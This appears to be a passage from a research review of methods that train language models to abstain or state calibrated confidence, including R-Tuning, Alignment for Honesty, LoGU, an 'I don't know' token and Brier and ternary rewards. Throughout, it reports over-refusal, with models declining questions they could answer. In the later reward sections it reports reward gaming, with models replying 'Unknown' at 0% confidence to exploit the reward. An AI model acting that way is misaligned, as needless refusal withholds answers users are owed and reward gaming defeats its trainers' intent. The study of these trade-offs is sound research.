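Ordinary instruction tuning gives the model a correct answer to imitate whether or not it has the fact. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, changed the examples in three steps:

1. The pretrained model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one and sorts the questions into "certain" and "uncertain".
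3. Fine-tuning teaches the correct answer in both cases, followed by a question about whether the model is sure. The reply to this is "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.

With this version, the model always gives an answer and expresses uncertainty only when asked the follow-up question. A second version, closer to what a chat user would need, replaces the answer to each uncertain question with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown".

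The table compares the second version with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, both applied to LLaMA-13B. Some shares are calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates. ParaRel consists of factual questions, such as where a person was born.

| Test questions | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | R-Tuning: right | R-Tuning: wrong | R-Tuning: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics in training | 67% | 33% | 38% | 6% | 56% |
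| ParaRel, new topics | 42% | 58% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| MMLU, topics in training | 43% | 57% | 24% | 18% | 57% |
| MMLU, new topics | 51% | 49% | 33% | 16% | 52% |

R-Tuning removed 68–88% of the wrong answers, but also 36–45% of the right ones. The paper's main accuracy figures don't show this loss because they cover only the questions the model answered. The smaller LLaMA-7B was far too cautious on MMLU. It answered only 10% of the questions on topics from its training and got 4% of all these questions right, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning.

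R-Tuning's labels probably explain much of the loss. LLaMA-13B answered 42% of the ParaRel questions on training topics correctly before fine-tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. It could therefore learn to answer many of the questions it missed at first, but R-Tuning taught it to decline them.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten replies per question instead of one. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B, which had already been through RLHF, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Their simplest method labels a question as unknown only if all ten replies are wrong, and trains the model to refuse unknown questions. Another method adds a statement of confidence before the answers to known questions. A third keeps all ten replies as separate examples and replaces each wrong one with a refusal, so a question with nine right replies produces nine answers and one refusal.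 Training on these examples with cross-entropy pushes the model to refuse about as often as it would have been wrong.

In the table, "needed refusals" is the share of questions the model refused among those it did not answer correctly either before or after training. "Needless refusals" is the share it refused among those it answered correctly before training.

| Version | Needed refusals | Needless refusals | Accuracy |
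|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Original model, told it may decline | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| SFT on correct answers only | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Refusal if all ten replies are wrong | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Refusal for each wrong reply | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The accuracy figures are slightly too high for the cautious models, because they count any reply that contains the right answer as correct, even if it also contains a refusal. Still, the trial shows that a model can learn to abstain selectively after RLHF. A prompt alone produced half as many needed refusals as the best version, so the original model already had some of this ability but did not show it by default.

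The methods transferred unevenly to new questions. On a separate set of unambiguous factual questions, the version that had refused most often when refusal was needed had a needless-refusal rate of 24.4%. Its accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 49.6% for the original model. The version that expressed its confidence in words was 49.5% accurate, nearly the same as the original.

The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 questions that the original model had generated and could answer correctly. SFT on correct answers alone lowered accuracy on these to 87.7%, while the models trained to refuse stayed at about 96%. The model was unlikely to know about a quarter of the answers in the training set, so the drop supports the hypothesis that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up.

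### Doubts inside longer answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single "I don't know" is of little use. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to express doubt about individual facts. GPT-4o split each reply into claims, checked them against Wikipedia or search results, and rewrote some of the false ones as specific doubts, such as "I am not sure when she was born". It then combined the claims into a new text for supervised fine-tuning.

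DPO followed, using preference pairs that ranked the corrected text above the original, and the original above a version that expressed doubt about true claims and left false ones unchanged. The table shows the average number of claims per biography written by Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Version | Right claims | Wrong claims | Expressed doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| After SFT | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
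| After SFT and DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

Preference optimization can therefore increase hedging if the preferred replies contain well-placed hedges. However, a model trained with DPO alone, without SFT, did not express uncertainty effectively, which fits Goldberg's suggestion that models should first learn hedging phrases by imitation.

Most of the errors disappeared without being replaced by hedges. Wrong claims fell by about 21 per biography, but the output contained only about 6 expressions of doubt, and average length fell from 401 tokens to 256. Correct claims also fell, by 31% in biographies, 23% on a set of questions about 38 topics, and 9% on subjects from real chatbot conversations, although the paper describes the method as preserving the total information content.

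To check whether the doubts were justified, the researchers turned each one into a direct question. They counted a doubt as accurate if it was specific and the model got the question wrong. In biographies, 81% of the doubts were accurate, but only 55% were on the 38 topics. On questions from a dataset absent from training, wrong claims fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per reply. Human raters found replies most helpful when doubts in the training texts were limited to 20% of the claims, and less helpful when the limit was 60%.

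The doubts in the training texts also need to match the model's own errors. SFT on texts built from its own errors raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's factual accuracy in biographies from 51.9% to 58.5%, while SFT on texts built from Mistral's errors lowered it to 46.8%.

### An "I don't know" token in pretraining

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, changed the pretraining objective. They added a token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabulary of the base Mistral-7B and continued pretraining on about a billion tokens from the Pile. When the model's most probable next token is wrong, the training target moves partly from the correct token to the new one. The share that moves is

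½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the top token)

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 60% and "France" 15%. The share of the target moved to "I don't know" is ½ × (1 − 0.15/0.60) = 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% "France" and 37.5% "I don't know". If the model's top token is correct, the target stays entirely on that token, and an extra penalty discourages the model from predicting "I don't know".

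The table compares this method with more pretraining on the same text under the ordinary loss, and with two ways of filtering the original model's answers. One filter rejects answers whose first token has a low probability, and the other rejects answers if repeated samples disagree in meaning. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined | PopQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
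|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 52% | 48% | 0% | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| "I don't know" token | 52% | 20% | 28% | 21% | 6% | 74% |
| Filter by first-token probability | 41% | 17% | 42% | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Filter by agreement between samples | 53% | 24% | 23% | 20% | 9% | 70% |

The training runs in the first two rows used the same text and differed only in the loss, so the new objective caused the abstentions. By abstaining, the model lost almost no right answers on TriviaQA but about two in five on the more obscure PopQA. The filters did nearly as well without any training, which is good evidence that the base model already had most of the information, and the new loss mainly taught the model to show it in its output.

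Without the objective's factor of ½ and extra penalty, the model learned to put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere. In the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, training broke down even with both safeguards. Cohen and colleagues tested the models without further post-training, so it is unclear whether the new token would stay useful after SFT and preference optimization.

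### Why a Brier reward favours the true probability

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

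p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

and its derivative with respect to q is

2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q)

The derivative is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected reward is highest at q = p. The table shows this for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
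| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.27 |

When q = p, the expected reward is p², so a model that states its confidence honestly still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns 0.04.

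The reward for a right answer is essential. Without it, an honest attempt at the 30% question scores −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Even with that reward, giving up is better if the developer doubles the penalty, because the honest attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. With the doubled penalty, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p, the chance of being right, is below 50%.

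### What different rewards did in training

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to answer. They then tested the trained models on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
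|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness alone was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same error rate that always stated 100% confidence would get the same ECE and AUROC. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other question sets, the calibration error fell greatly but was still 0.21, which is not good calibration.

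Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence improved calibration, but the reward mattered more. On HotpotQA, this request lowered the ECE of the model rewarded only for correctness to just 0.34, while the Brier-trained model achieved 0.09 even without the analysis. In a separate trial on mathematics, starting with a short round of SFT gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without SFT.

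The correctness-only model had not stated its confidence during training, so these runs differed in more than the reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by having models state a confidence under every reward. Models trained with the correctness-only reward were the most overconfident, while those trained with a reward combining correctness and Brier score were well calibrated. The pattern was similar across three small models, except for one trained on a mathematics set, where many replies had an invalid format.

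They also found the loophole that the formula predicts. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three sets of questions.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA with sources removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75% | 39% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | 75% | 38% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

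Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. The model with the doubled penalty stopped trying to answer DeepMath problems but kept its accuracy on BigMath, even on hard problems where it was right only 32% of the time. A reward that allows this strategy therefore doesn't always lead a model to adopt it. A reward that is safe in theory can also reduce accuracy, and one such reward lowered it from 53% to 33% on easy DeepMath problems.

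### Paying for abstention

A ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error, so a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below L/(1 + L). Wei and colleagues tested a penalty of 1. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate models with different penalties and called the method "reinforced hesitation". The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition problems, with some shares calculated from the others.

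| Penalty L | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Training with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by one point. A penalty of 10 lowered that share by almost 26 points. The extra abstentions can look like over-refusal, but they suit a user for whom an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good. That user benefits from an answer only if it has more than a 91% chance of being right, and the penalty-1 model was right on about three-quarters of the additional questions that the penalty-10 model declined.

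The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the models abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, probably because there were no right answers to reinforce, as in KARL.

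Some abstentions depended on chance. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 could often solve a puzzle that it had just declined. When the researchers repeated the puzzle each time the model abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

The trade-off between errors and abstentions also appeared on medical questions, including those in a second test that the models had not trained on. A single model that received the penalty in its prompt did less well. It abstained only slightly more at higher penalties, much like Moon's models trained on stated thresholds.

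Ternary rewards and Brier rewards are closely related. Tan and colleagues prove that a developer can build a sound confidence reward by averaging ternary rewards over many thresholds. Suppose that a stated confidence of q counts as answering at every threshold t below q and as abstaining at every threshold above it. If the average gives each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), then:

- A right answer earns the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to q, which is 1 − (1 − q)².
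- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each threshold below q. Multiplying by the weight gives 2t, so the total loss is q².

Damani and colleagues used these rewards. A ternary reward trains the model for one level of risk, while the Brier reward trains it for all levels at once.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a model to state its true chance of being right, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and mathematics problems. On a hard mathematics test, the model's log-scale gain in the ratio of right answers to hallucinations was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which it was not trained on, its calibration error was about the same as those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its accuracy was much lower. The low accuracy makes the SimpleQA result less impressive, because a model that is seldom right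 can be well calibrated just by stating low confidence on everything.

### When stated confidence doesn't guide decisions

The Brier reward trains a model to state calibrated confidence, but not to abstain. A model that is 5% sure should still give its best answer and state 5%, leaving someone else to decide whether to use it. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were trained directly to abstain, with one trained on the Brier reward, whose answers they accepted only above a confidence threshold. The two approaches scored equally when errors were not penalized, but direct training on abstention scored higher whenever they were.

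The stated percentages can also contradict one another. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer could be right, the total should not have exceeded 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other question sets.

Telling a model the penalty for errors may not help either. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points per error on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong on more than 10% of questions. But the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA generally abstained more as the penalty rose, so the effect seems to depend on the models and the kind of question.

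LACIE, introduced by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal in 2024, trains a model on a listener's reaction to its answers. As Damani and colleagues describe it, a second model judges how confident each answer sounds, and the first model's reward depends on that judgement. According to Tan and colleagues, the method makes models abstain more often when they are unsure. It is relevant to ordinary hedging because a listener responds to wording, whereas a program that checks only the final answer does not. A plain "It's Nouadhibou" would mislead a listener where "I think it's Nouadhibou, but I'm not sure" might not.

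Fewer trials have trained models to express uncertainty in words. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on verbalized uncertainty published since 2022 and found that most relied on prompting and expressed uncertainty only as numbers.

### Costs, transfer and use by developers

The table compares the remedies by the training stage they changed. Each row covers the tests for which both the effect and the drawbacks are known.

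| Remedy | Stage | Benefit | Cost in right answers | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" token, Cohen and colleagues | Pretraining | PopQA errors: 65% → 6% | 35% → 21% on PopQA, almost none on TriviaQA | Learned from general text and worked on several question sets |
| R-Tuning with replaced answers, Zhang and colleagues | SFT | ParaRel errors: 33% → 6% | 67% → 38% | Similar on new topics, with 70% of questions declined |
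| *Alignment for Honesty*, refusal for each wrong reply, Yang and colleagues | SFT after RLHF | Needed refusals: 0% → 68% | 73.7% → 68.9% | Needless refusals rose from 16% to 24% on another set |
| LoGU, Yang and colleagues | SFT, then DPO | Wrong claims per biography: 27.9 → 6.5 | 17.7 → 12.3 claims | Fewer errors on a new dataset |
| Correctness and Brier reward, Damani and colleagues | RL | ECE: 0.37 → 0.03 | 63.0% → 62.1% | ECE of 0.21 on other sets |
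| Ternary reward with a penalty of 1, Mohamadi and colleagues | RL | Errors: 11.4% → 6.3% | 88.6% → 87.6% | A similar trade-off carried over between two medical tests |

The drawbacks cannot be compared directly because the trials used different models and questions. A calibration reward also has an advantage in this column because it never requires the model to withhold an answer.

Some developers report related steps. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched Llama 3's instruction data to the model's existing knowledge. The K2 Team included abstention in the reinforcement learning of its largest K2-Horizon model. Wu and colleagues work at ByteDance's AI research group, but their experiment used an open Qwen model. R-Tuning is common in research, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) cites its "broad adoption" as a reason for testing it on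 models that look up documents before answering.
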